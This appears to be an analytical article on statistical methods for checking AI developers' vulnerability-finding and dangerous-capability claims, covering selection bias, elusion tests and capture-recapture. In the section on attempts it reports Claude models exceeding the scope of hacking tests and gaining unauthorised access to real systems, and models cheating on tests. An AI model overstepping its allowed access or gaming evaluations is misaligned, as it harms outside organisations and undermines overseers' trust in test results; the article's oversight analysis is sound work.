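The gap between the worst-case bounds equals the share of the list that nobody has reviewed, which was 83 percentage points in November. A random sample of 300 findings with 270 confirmed gives an interval less than 7 points wide. Such an interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, while the worst-case bounds always contain it if the reviewers' verdicts are correct.

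Neither extreme is plausible. Since 94% of the reviewed candidates were real, it is implausible that all 31,590 unreviewed ones are false. The bounds are useful because they show what the reviews establish without any assumption about the unreviewed candidates. Choosing a figure between 15.8% and 99.0% requires such an assumption.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied the same problem, which they call verification bias, since at least the 1980s. They measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its results with those of a more reliable examination, such as a biopsy. Because that examination may be expensive or risky, doctors often give it mainly to patients who tested positive, which distorts the estimate of the test's accuracy.

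*Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. The test is positive for 80 of the sick people and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors then examine all 170 people who tested positive but only 83 of the 830 who tested negative, and find two sick people among those 83. The test detected 80 of the 82 sick people they examined, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. The true figure is 80%, because another 18 sick people tested negative and were never examined.

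A correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 scales up the results in each group to the group's full size. Two of the 83 people examined after a negative result were sick, so about 20 of all 830 people who tested negative would be, and the corrected sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. Alonzo describes a study of a heart test in 487 patients, in which doctors verified 62.5% of the positive results and 6.9% of the negative ones. The correction lowered the test's apparent sensitivity from 74% to 24%.

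However, choosing whom to examine by the test result alone does not bias the share of positive results that are correct. In Alonzo's example, this share is 80 out of 170, or 47%, with or without the missing examinations. It corresponds to the true-positive rate of a list of findings, because every item on the list is a positive result from the model. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues warn in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the share becomes biased if doctors also use other information about the patient to choose whom to examine.

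For Anthropic's list, severity is one piece of other information, and the Begg–Greenes method can correct for it as weights correct a stratified sample. In May, reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the severe-rated candidates they examined. By subtraction, they also seem to have confirmed about 139 of the 148 lower-rated ones, or 94%. Scaling both groups up to their full sizes gives 93.0% for the whole list, slightly more than the published 90.8%. This is some evidence against the suspicion that reviewing severe findings first inflated the rate.

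The evidence is weak because each of the 148 reviews then represents 114 candidates. The correction assumes that reviewers picked the 148 as if at random from the lower-rated candidates. If reviewers chose candidates because the bugs were easy to reproduce or belonged to projects they were already working on, weighting by severity would not remove the bias. As de Groot and colleagues note, nobody can test this assumption with the existing data because it concerns unrecorded information.

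Verification bias is a greater danger for claims about severity. If eight of the 148 lower-rated findings had turned out to be severe, reviewers would have seen 1,102 severe flaws, including the 1,094 confirmed among findings the model rated severe. The model would have rated 99% of these flaws as severe. Scaled up to the full list, however, the results would imply about 910 severe flaws that the model had underrated and the projected 3,873 that it had rated severe, reducing its share to 81%.

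### How a small preference cancels a large sample

It is tempting to think that 6,376 reviews must be informative however the developer chose them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for how much a large but selected sample is worth. It starts from an exact expression for the error of the sample rate:

p̂ − p = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here p̂ is the rate among the reviewed findings, p is the rate for the whole list, and f is the share of the list that reviewers have examined. The standard deviation, σ = √(p(1 − p)), measures how much the findings vary. The correlation across the whole list between being reviewed and being real is ρ. It is zero if real and false findings are equally likely to be reviewed, and positive if real ones are more likely to be. Statisticians also use ρ for the correlation within projects in cluster sampling, which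 is a different quantity.

A simple random sample of size m from a long list has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's expression and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the number of random reviews that would typically produce an error as large:

m = f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

In November, reviewers had examined 6,376 candidates and had not examined 31,590, so f/(1 − f) was 0.202. Meng gives 0.05 as an example of a correlation that most people would consider small. With that value, 1/ρ² is 400, and the 6,376 chosen reviews are worth about 81 random ones.

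A correlation of 0.05 could arise without deliberate cherry-picking, for example if reviewers put off findings they couldn't reproduce and so examined 17.4% of the real findings on the list but 10.8% of the false ones. The true rate would then be about 91%, three points below the published 94.2%. A reader who treated the reviews as random would calculate a 95% interval of 93.7% to 94.8%, which is well above the true rate. With a correlation of 0.2, the true rate would be about 75%.

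More reviews help little while the preference lasts. At the same correlation, the 1,900 reviews in May were about as informative as 36 random ones. Reviewers would have to get through about 27,100 of the 37,966 candidates for chosen reviews to be as informative as 1,000 random ones. The calculated interval still shrinks with every batch, so readers become more confident in a wrong figure, a problem Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

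He found a real case in the 2016 American presidential election. Surveys had underestimated support for Donald Trump, and comparing one large survey with the election results gave a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting him. With a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same analysis to a poll for the 2024 election. It shows that if the correlation and the sampled share stay fixed, the error relative to the margin pollsters would normally report grows with the square root of the sample size.

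The value of 0.05 for Anthropic's list is only an illustration. The true correlation could be closer to zero, or negative if the reviewed findings are worse than the others. Nobody can estimate it from the reviews alone, because they contain no unreviewed findings for comparison. Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues confirm in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) that estimating it requires outside information or a model of how the selection worked. Meng could calculate it only because an election eventually counts every vote.

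The formula also covers only errors due to selection. *Big data, big problems* (2021) stresses this limitation in a reply to researchers who had used the formula to judge surveys about COVID-19 vaccination. Mistaken verdicts and vague definitions cause further errors.

### What auditing standards forbid

Financial auditors have a rule for this situation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Its *AS 1105* lets an auditor test all items, specific items or a sample. Specific items include those that look suspicious and all those above a certain amount. The standard says the results from testing specific items "cannot be projected to the entire population".

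*Audit Sampling* (Ang, 2013), an article for accountants in Singapore, gives the example of an auditor who tests every sale above S$10,000. This gives the auditor no audit evidence about the smaller sales. Under the AUASB's Australian standard, a procedure counts as audit sampling only if every item has a chance of selection.

These rules bind financial auditors, and no law applies them to lists of vulnerabilities. Under them, the May result would have covered only 1,752 candidates, 1,094 of which were severe vulnerabilities. The rules would not have allowed extending that rate to the other 4,450. If the firms had reviewed every candidate that the model rated critical, they could have reported a result for that group, but still not for the rest.

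Under the PCAOB standard, obtaining more evidence of the same type also cannot compensate for poor quality. By that reasoning, a large number of reviews does not make up for the way they were chosen.

### What a chosen sample can support

A sample chosen by the developer can prove that the model can find serious flaws, and it can also support a minimum count. If the reviewers' verdicts are right, Anthropic's models had produced at least 6,009 real findings by November. The minimum for distinct flaws may be lower, because Anthropic discovered in the autumn that many of its reported findings were duplicates. A minimum is enough for many decisions. For example, someone asking whether a model can find a thousand severe vulnerabilities in open-source software had an answer in May, without any projection.

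An estimate for the whole list is legitimate if the analyst states the assumption behind it and shows how the result changes with that assumption. Alonzo describes a method for this, which the statistician Xiao-Hua Zhou proposed for medical tests in 1993. The analyst assumes a value for a ratio, which in this case is the chance that a real finding gets reviewed divided by the chance that a false one does. As of November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings and rejected 367, or 16.4 real findings for every false one. Dividing 16.4 by the assumed ratio gives the number of real findings per false one on the whole list.

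| Chance of review, real compared with false | Real share of unreviewed findings | Real share of whole list | Real findings on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 98% | 97% | 36,800 |
| Equally likely | 94% | 94% | 35,800 |
| Twice as likely | 88% | 89% | 33,800 |
| 5 times | 73% | 77% | 29,100 |
| 10 times | 56% | 62% | 23,600 |
| 20 times | 35% | 45% | 17,100 |

A reader can now disagree about one number, the ratio of a real finding's chance of being reviewed to a false one's, instead of accepting or rejecting the published rate. If that ratio was at most 2, at least 89% of the list is real. For most of the list to be false, the ratio would have to be more than 16, which would take a very strong preference for reviewing real findings. The ratio can't exceed 87, the value at which every real finding has already been reviewed and the result equals the lower worst-case bound.

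Critics also make conditional estimates. In June, Garrity considered what would happen if the 21,000 unreviewed candidates turned out like the reviewed ones, and concluded that the backlog would remain about as daunting. That assumption is good enough for planning how many reviewers to hire, but it is riskier to rely on when judging how dangerous a model is.

### The case for Anthropic's approach

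Anthropic attached conditions to both projections. The April article said the company could not be certain of the severity ratings, and the May update said its total came from applying current rates to the model's own estimates. Anthropic also published the figures needed to test the projections, including the 62.4% that undermined the earlier one. Many readers and news reports nevertheless left out the conditions.

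Reviewing severe findings first also protects people who use the software. If reviewers had drawn their 1,900 candidates at random in May, only about 510 would have had high or critical ratings. At the rates Anthropic reported, reviewers would have confirmed about 320 severe vulnerabilities instead of 1,094. Random sampling would have produced a better statistic, but a company that delayed hundreds of reports of dangerous flaws to get it would deserve criticism.

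A small random portion would have reduced the number of confirmed severe vulnerabilities much less. If 300 of the reviews had gone to randomly drawn candidates instead of severe-rated ones, about 80 of the 300 would have had severe ratings anyway. Reviewers would have confirmed roughly 140 fewer severe vulnerabilities by May, but readers would have had estimates for the whole list with a margin of error of at most 6 percentage points.

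The best argument for trusting the published rate is that it has not fallen. It was 90.8% in May, 91.4% in the late-August figures that Garrity examined, and 94.2% in November. Subtracting the May totals from the November ones suggests that reviewers confirmed about 4,283 of the 4,476 candidates they examined in between, or 96%. If Anthropic had sent its surest findings first and progressively weaker ones later, the share confirmed should have fallen. The company Echo had reason to expect such a decline, having warned in the summer that 90.8% might describe only the best candidates.

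The rise does not show that reviewers had reached the weaker part of the list. Nearly 15,000 candidates joined the list between May and November. In a list sorted by severity, new severe findings go ahead of old minor ones, so reviewers could complete thousands of reviews without moving further down it. The November figures also include findings from other Claude models. A better model, a stricter automatic filter, more lenient reviewers or a larger share of easily confirmed memory errors could each have raised the rate.

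A biased sample can still track changes over time if the bias stays the same. *Big data, big problems* objects that Meng's correlation doesn't help judge a survey used for that purpose. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the bias stayed the same.

Reviewers could estimate how many findings on the list are real by checking a random sample of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates, and the completed reviews would still count. Suppose they checked 300 and found that 240, or 80%, were real. Adding the 6,009 already confirmed gives about 31,300 real findings on the list, with a 95% range of about 29,900 to 32,700. The estimate would depend on the 300, because only they provide evidence about the candidates nobody had chosen for review.

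## Findings that were missed or never reported

Checking every finding on a developer's list does not show what the list is missing. Suppose a developer reports 20 vulnerabilities in some software and reviewers confirm all 20. The share of reported vulnerabilities that are real is 100% whether the software contains 25 vulnerabilities or 2,500. But the list's *recall*, the share of existing vulnerabilities that it includes, is 80% in the first case and 0.8% in the second.

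Omissions matter most when a developer reports that a capability is weak or absent, as it may be tempted to do if a dangerous result would delay a release. The few flaws it lists may all be genuine even if others are missing. A flaw can be missing because the model overlooked it, the model's own filter rejected it, or the developer left it out. Four checks can help detect these omissions.

| Check | What it can reveal | Main limit |
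|---|---|---|
| Random sample of empty and rejected runs | Findings that the filter or the developer dropped | Reviewers cannot easily see what the model overlooked |
| Known flaws planted in the software | Share of flaws that reach the list | Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Repeat search by an independent team | Particular flaws that the first search missed | Similar methods miss the same flaws |
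| Capture–recapture | Estimated number of flaws that no search has found | The estimate depends on how the searches overlap |

### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have a similar problem when one side in a lawsuit must hand over its relevant documents and the other side cannot see what the search missed. An elusion test examines a random sample of the documents that were not handed over as relevant. The law firm Sidley describes its use in a patent dispute over neck-worn fans. Deal Genius had to sample its "null set", which combined the documents that matched no search term with those its reviewers had judged irrelevant. According to the court decision, published by FindLaw, the null set held 590,706 documents, and a sample of 2,397 contained two relevant ones. Each sampled document represents about 246, so the null set held an estimated 490 or so relevant documents, with a 95% range of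 roughly 60 to 1,800.

For a vulnerability search, the null set is every run that ended without a reported finding, including runs whose reports the model's filter rejected. Suppose a model makes 10,000 runs, and the developer reports 200 findings, all real and each from a different run. The checker draws 300 of the other 9,800 runs and finds that three had identified a real flaw. That 1% rate implies about 98 dropped flaws, so the developer's list contains about 67% of what the model found. The 95% range for this share is about 41% to 91%. Even if none of the 300 runs had identified a flaw, by the zero-failure rule nearly 1% of the 9,800 runs could still contain one.

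*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association of electronic-evidence specialists, recommends sampling the accepted documents and the reviewed rejects as well as the null set (the documents set aside without review). Recall depends on all three groups, because reviewers may have accepted false items or rejected real ones.

Sampling the leftovers works better for documents than for code. A lawyer can tell whether a document is relevant by reading it, but a reviewer cannot establish that a file has no vulnerability without a long search. The sample therefore exposes discarded findings well but is likely to miss flaws that the model never noticed. In Deal Genius's case, the company reviewed its own leftovers, but an outside checker should review those from a developer's runs.

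### Planting known flaws

To measure what the whole process misses, the checker can put known flaws into private copies of the software and have the developer run its usual search without knowing where they are. If 40 of 50 planted flaws reach the final list, the estimated recall is 80%, with an exact 95% interval of 66% to 90%. Planted false findings can't replace this test, because they test the reviewers rather than the search.

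Competitions provide ready-made sets of known flaws. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) tests a vulnerability-finding system on 40 flaws from AIxCC, an American government competition for such systems. The system found 36, compared with 29 for the competition's winner. Its filter wrongly classified one of the 36 as a false positive, but another part of the system still triggered that flaw. Recording the result of each stage makes it possible to distinguish flaws the search never reached from flaws the filter discarded.

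The result applies to natural flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, met this difficulty when they planted problems in AI tests to develop automatic scanners. In some tests, they gave the model the answer in advance. The scanners almost always detected this when the model was also told to reveal it. Without that instruction, the model often solved the task honestly or left little trace of having seen the answer. Known flaws from public sources are also a problem, because the model may have memorized them from its training data. New flaws of varied types and difficulty make a better test.

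### Searching the same software again

A second team can search the same version of the software without seeing the first team's list of flaws. Each confirmed flaw that only the second team finds is a proven omission from that list, and reanalyzing the list could not have revealed it.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows how much a second search can add. The company had searched 15 open-source projects with separate copies of Mythos Preview, each assigned to particular parts of the code, and found 21 vulnerabilities. It then gave 45 copies a shared forum and let them decide where to look. This group found 266 vulnerabilities, only 12 of which were among the original 21, so someone who checked only the first search's findings would not have learned of the other 254.

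The group used about four times as much computation as the separate copies, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities it found lay outside the core directories assigned to those copies, so the comparison does not show that the group was better at searching. Another copy of a model also made the final decisions about which findings were new and valid. When a developer's claims are checked this way, people should confirm the extra findings, and the records of both searches should include the places searched and the amount of computation used.

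If a second team tests the same model and finds far more dangerous capabilities than the developer reported, the developer may have tested it weakly or left findings out. Logs of the developer's test runs can help distinguish the two. A second search that finds nothing new is reassuring only if it used different methods, because similar searches tend to miss the same things.

### Estimating what every search missed

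Ecologists use the capture–recapture method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake.

In Anthropic's experiment, the group found 12 (57%) of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate copies found. The group found about 133 vulnerabilities in the core directories. If that is also 57% of the total there, those directories contain about 233. This method can't be used to estimate the number in the rest of the code, because the separate copies were not told to search there.

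In November 2026, the company Echo compared vulnerability searches by GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic on the same versions of three widely used open-source packages. Its press release, carried by IT Business Net as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), reports 446 raw findings. Echo removed repeats, unreachable issues, documented behaviour and false positives, which left 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's findings, 20 in two models' findings and one in all three.

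The statistician Anne Chao's estimator uses this overlap to estimate the total:

N̂ = D + ((t − 1)/t) × f₁²/(2f₂)

Here D is the number of distinct issues, t is the number of searches, f₁ is the number of issues found by exactly one search, and f₂ is the number found by exactly two. For Echo's study, the estimated total is 121 + (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20), or about 288 issues. The models would then have missed about 167 issues, more than the 121 they found. Because the overlap counts are subject to chance, the 95% range for the total is about 210 to 420.

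A simple case shows where the 288 comes from. Suppose there are 288 issues, and each of three models independently has a one-in-six chance of finding each issue. On average, 100 issues will be found by exactly one model, 20 by exactly two, one or two by all three, and about 167 by none.

In practice, some issues are harder to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose some software has 100 easy flaws, each with a 50% chance of being found in any one search, and 1,000 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. Three searches will find about 230 flaws in total. The easy flaws produce most of the overlap, so the searches look more thorough than they are, and the estimator gives about 450 flaws instead of 1,100. Statisticians therefore treat Chao's figure as a lower bound, which makes Echo's result "at least about 288".

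False positives push the estimate up, because each is likely to come from only one model and so increases f₁, which the formula squares. If 30 of the 100 issues that only one model found were false, removing them would lower the estimate from 288 to about 173. Some of Echo's 121 issues may well be false. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that Echo sent the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical to automatic testing, which confirmed 31 as high. Some of the other 24 may be real but less severe. Agreement between models is not a substitute for such testing, because only one of the eight raw findings that all three models had flagged survived the filtering.

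Counting two reports of the same flaw as separate flaws also reduces the overlap. If ten of the 100 single-model issues were really five issues that two models had described differently, the estimate would be about 224.

The lower bound also assumes that the searches are about equally thorough and do not specialise. If one search found half of 1,000 equally difficult flaws and two others found a tenth each, the estimator would give about 1,450. If each model concentrated on a different kind of bug, their findings would rarely overlap even if together they had found nearly everything. Echo's 288 is a reasonable minimum only if its issues are real and correctly matched, and the models did not specialise in different kinds of issue.

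Software testers have long debated estimates of how many flaws remain undiscovered after fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) treats a program's behaviours as species and uses the rare ones to estimate how many remain undiscovered. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects capture–recapture for fuzzing because it is unclear when two crashes come from the same flaw and because the searches are not independent. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing the estimators on artificial programs for which the right answer is known.

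Even a reliable estimator covers only flaws that the searches could have found. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) makes this point about fuzzers, which cannot generate every possible input. If no model in Echo's study could recognise a certain kind of flaw, flaws of that kind would be missing from the 288 too.

### When the unit is an attempt

Many tests of dangerous capabilities in biology or autonomous action produce transcripts rather than a list of findings. The model attempts a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure or getting past a restriction on a computer, and the developer keeps a transcript of the attempt. The sampling frame is then the list of attempts.

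Readers can calculate a rate when a report gives the number of attempts. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If further runs under the same conditions behaved like these, a 95% interval for the rate would be 11% to 35%.

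The list must include every attempt that anyone started, including those that failed, were aborted or were excluded by the developer. Each entry must give the task, model version, tools, time limit and outcome, along with the reason for any exclusion. UK AISI notes that a failure may reflect a bug or a refusal instead of a lack of ability. The institute examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 hacking tasks, and Mohl and colleagues report that one model refused about 30% of its tasks through the tool for submitting answers. If a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 14, its success rate is 14% of all tasks but 20% of those it tried. The second figure matters more to someone who can disable the refusals.

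An incomplete list of transcripts can hide the most serious case. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet. It had relied on AI agents to find these transcripts quickly, but they missed a set containing a fourth incident, so even a careful review of the 141,000 could not have found it. Staff discovered the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

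Anthropic then broadened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is weak evidence of high recall, since a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search. Better evidence would come from an elusion test, in which people read a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag.

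### Reading a sample of transcripts

Transcripts can be as long as a novel, so developers use models to scan them. Mohl and colleagues, who include staff from AISI, measured how much these scanners miss. They scanned transcripts from widely used AI tests for four kinds of problem, such as tasks whose answer the model could look up. For each test, they aimed to have people grade a random 25 of the transcripts a scanner had flagged and a random 25 of those it had not. They weighted each graded transcript by the number of transcripts it represented, as in any stratified sample.

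The weights changed the results considerably. The table gives the share of problems that a scanner based on GPT-5.4 caught.

| Problem | In the graded sample | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Model could reach the answer | 52 of 62 (84%) | 70% |
| Unclear answer format | 14 of 20 (70%) | 25% |
| Task solvable by guessing | 18 of 19 (95%) | 93% |
| Broken tools | 9 of 10 (90%) | 74% |

The scanner missed only six of the 20 cases of unclear answer formats in the graded sample, but those six represented many more because they came from the much larger group of unflagged transcripts. Grading only the flagged transcripts would have revealed none of these misses.

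The true recall may be lower still. The graders could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced them, and Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that people also overlook problems in long transcripts. The 59 clean checks that rule out a violation rate of 5% are enough only if readers catch every violation. If they catch only half, they would find violations in 2.5% of transcripts when the true rate is 5%, and 119 clean checks would be needed. Both figures assume independent transcripts, so more are needed if some are repeated attempts at the same task.

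Successful attempts need checking too, because a model can pass a test by cheating. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses AI tools to find such cases in its own tests. A checker who reads only the failed attempts would correct only the errors that make a model look weak, so the corrected results could overstate its capabilities.

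### Tests that were too weak

Sampling cannot make up for attempts the developer never made. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a dangerous task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% in ten attempts and 98% in 200. A developer that stops after ten can truthfully report no successes, and an auditor who reads all ten transcripts will find none either.

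A model that fails a task can also succeed when given better tools and instructions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls this difference in performance the elicitation gap and cites work by METR in which the gap was much larger than the difference between model versions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger computing budgets and let them resubmit answers, but used only one simple set-up. It presents its results as a conservative lower bound on what more computation can achieve.

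A developer that claims a capability is absent should report the number of attempts per task, the computing budget and the tools the model had. The checker can pick some of the failed tasks at random and have an independent team rerun the model on them with more computation and better tools. If the model then solves some of them, the developer's failure rate reflected the limits of its test more than the limits of the model.

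## What current disclosures allow a reader to conclude

Most readers of a developer's announcement cannot draw a sample or rerun the model, so they have only the published figures to judge. Anthropic's dashboard gives the total number of candidate flaws and the number that people have reviewed. Other companies have mostly published the flaws that remained at the end of their process.

OpenAI has made two large disclosures. Earlier in 2026, it introduced Codex Security, a tool that scans customers' code, and gave the number of severe findings from 30 days of use. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which it published on 4 November, covers a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Microsoft's scanning system, codenamed MDASH, combines more than 100 specialised AI agents. *Defense at AI speed* (Microsoft, 2026) covers flaws it found in Windows, and *Lessons from 59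 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) covers a later search of Linux. The table adds Mozilla's Firefox results, which Anthropic relayed in May.

| Disclosure | List counted and dated? | How items were selected | Checked by | What counted as real | Margin of error | Open to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, open-source search | 37,966 candidates on 2 November 2026 | Severe findings first | Six hired firms (6,376 findings) | A real bug, even if known or unlikely to be fixed | None given | Published findings; hashes for some others |
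| OpenAI, Codex Security | 11,353 severe findings in 30 days | No rule given | Automatic tests where possible | No definition given | None given | 14 CVE numbers from open-source projects |
| OpenAI, Linux | 1,724 flaws from one run | 948 that the system could exploit | Human researchers, before reporting | Administrator access in a test | Not needed for a count | Public Linux patches |
| Mozilla, Firefox 150 | 271 fixed flaws | Flaws that Mozilla fixed | Mozilla | Mozilla fixed it | Not needed for a count | Public source code |
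| Microsoft, Windows | 16 flaws; no candidate count | Highest-confidence findings go to engineers | Microsoft | Microsoft patched it | Not needed for a count | Advisories only |
| Microsoft, Linux | 59 reports | Findings sent to maintainers | Linux maintainers (38 fixes merged) | A merged fix | Not needed for a count | Public Linux patches |

### Counts of confirmed flaws

Mozilla's 271 fixes are stronger evidence of real flaws than an outside reviewer's verdict, because Firefox's maintainers judged the flaws worth fixing. A reader may conclude that Mythos Preview helped find at least 271 genuine flaws in one product. The number does not show how often the model was wrong, because it would be the same whether the model had produced 300 reports or 3,000.

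Anthropic adds that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing two models on the same product is better evidence of progress than a long list of flaws found with one model. But part of the increase may come from a longer or better organised search. A fair comparison would give both models the same code and computing budget.

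Microsoft sent Linux's maintainers 59 reports. According to Zhang, 38 led to merged fixes, 33 received CVE numbers, and the researchers demonstrated eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. A reader may conclude that at least 38 of the reports described problems worth fixing. The true-positive rate could be higher than 64% (38 out of 59), because maintainers may still accept some of the other 21. The eight working attacks are much better evidence of danger than the CVE numbers, which indicate little about severity because the kernel's own team assigns them to almost any fix that might affect security.

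Google's early reports on its AI agent Big Sleep were also counts of this kind. In August 2025 the company announced the first 20 vulnerabilities the agent had found and said that a human expert had reviewed each one before Google reported it. A reader can conclude from these reports that the agent could find real flaws, but can't tell how many false ones the expert rejected.

The largest such count comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities by May, most of them in the partners' own software. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, but the announcement includes no figure for either. Anthropic says it cannot describe most of these flaws until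 users have installed the patches. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but a company could still publish how many findings its staff checked and how many they rejected.

A reader may conclude that the partners found the model useful on their own code, but cannot add the ten thousand to the open-source figures as if outside firms had reviewed both in the same way.

### Relative improvements without a starting rate

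Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) in 30 days and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. OpenAI also announced that false-positive rates had fallen by more than 50% during the tool's trial, and that the rate of findings with overstated severity had fallen by more than 90%.

A relative reduction is hard to interpret without the starting rate. If 80% of findings were false before the reduction, halving that share would mean about 6,800 of the 11,353 findings were real. If 10% were false, about 10,800 would be real. Both results fit the announcement. OpenAI also says that noise fell by 84% "in one case", but this is an example the company chose, not an average.

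OpenAI reports that critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of scanned commits and presents this as a sign that the tool creates little noise. A low rate means that reviewers have few findings to read, but it does not show that those findings are correct. The rate would be the same if all 792 critical findings were false.

The announcement also lists vulnerabilities that the tool found when OpenAI scanned open-source projects, with 14 CVE numbers assigned. Outsiders can inspect these vulnerabilities, but they are not a sample of the 11,353 findings in the trial customers' code. A reader may conclude that Codex Security can find real vulnerabilities and that OpenAI measured an improvement. To estimate how many of the 11,353 findings are real, the reader would also need the current true-positive rate and an account of how OpenAI measured it.

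### Filters before human review

OpenAI and Microsoft both use software to remove weak findings before people see them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes software that merges duplicates, filters out likely false positives and sends the findings with the strongest evidence to security engineers. At Microsoft, models from several families debate each candidate finding in Windows, and a separate system then tries to prove it, so that "only the highest-confidence findings" reach the engineers.

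If those engineers confirm 95% of the findings they receive, that rate applies only to findings that passed the filter. It is the right rate for an engineer deciding whether to read the next report, and it may also be right for estimating danger, because an attacker could build a similar filter. It does not cover the candidates the filter rejected, some of which may be real. A company that publishes a confirmation rate should therefore say which stage of the pipeline it applies to and how many candidates entered and left that stage.

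According to iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs*, Microsoft did not publish the false-positive rate or the number of candidates behind the 16 Windows flaws. A reader may conclude that MDASH found 16 real flaws, four of them critical, but cannot calculate how many attempts failed for each success.

Microsoft published a test with planted flaws, which most developers have not done. Its researchers put 21 vulnerabilities in a private driver, a small program that controls a device, and then ran MDASH on it. The system found all 21 and reported no false ones. iTnews adds that Microsoft uses this unreleased driver in job interviews and that it does not appear in language models' training data, so the system could not have memorised the answers.

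If the planted flaws resemble natural ones, a result of 21 out of 21 gives an exact 95% interval of 84% to 100% for the share of such flaws that MDASH finds. However, the driver is a single small program, and a good candidate has to be able to find a flaw designed for an interview in limited time. Microsoft also tested MDASH on five years of confirmed vulnerabilities in two Windows components, and it found 96% of them in one and 100% in the other. That test is more realistic because the flaws were natural, but somebody had already found all of them.

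### Linux flaws that the model exploited

OpenAI's Linux search largely replaced the reviewer's opinion with a practical test of whether the system could use a flaw to turn an ordinary user's access into administrator access. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes an Axios report that the system identified 1,724 flaws and exploited 948 of them, for about $1.2 million. Human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them to maintainers.

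Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system reproduced all 1,724 flaws in isolated environments and successfully exploited 948 of them. The lack of a working exploit for the other 45% does not show that those flaws were false. A real flaw may crash the machine without giving anyone control of it, or the system may have failed to write an attack that a better system could write. The 948 is therefore a minimum for the number of flaws an attacker could exploit under the test conditions.

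Many of the 948 flaws may not have been secret. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws. If this share applies to the 948, about 630 were new. The known flaws are still evidence that the system can write attacks, but they are weaker evidence of how many unknown flaws it could give an attacker.

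A reader may conclude that OpenAI's model can produce large numbers of working attacks on Linux, which is a much stronger claim than that it can find suspected bugs. An outsider could check this with little work because the attack programs already exist. If OpenAI froze its list of 948 programs and let a university run a random 59 of them on clean machines, and all 59 worked, the university could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the programs on the list fail.

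### An outside check of AI reviews

Outside researchers have done a small check of this kind on the Linux kernel. Several systems, including Google's Sashiko, use AI to review proposed changes to the kernel and describe possible bugs in words. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) presents ReproCue, a tool that tries to turn such a review into a program that triggers the bug. It succeeded for 49 of 100 recent AI reviews. The researchers sent those 49 to the maintainers, who replied to 35 and confirmed 34 of those.

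Maintainers confirmed 97% of the reports they answered. The share of all 49 reports that were real could be anywhere from 69%, if every unanswered report was false, to 98%, if every one was real. For all 100 reviews, the range is 34% to 99%, because nobody asked the maintainers about the 51 that the tool could not reproduce.

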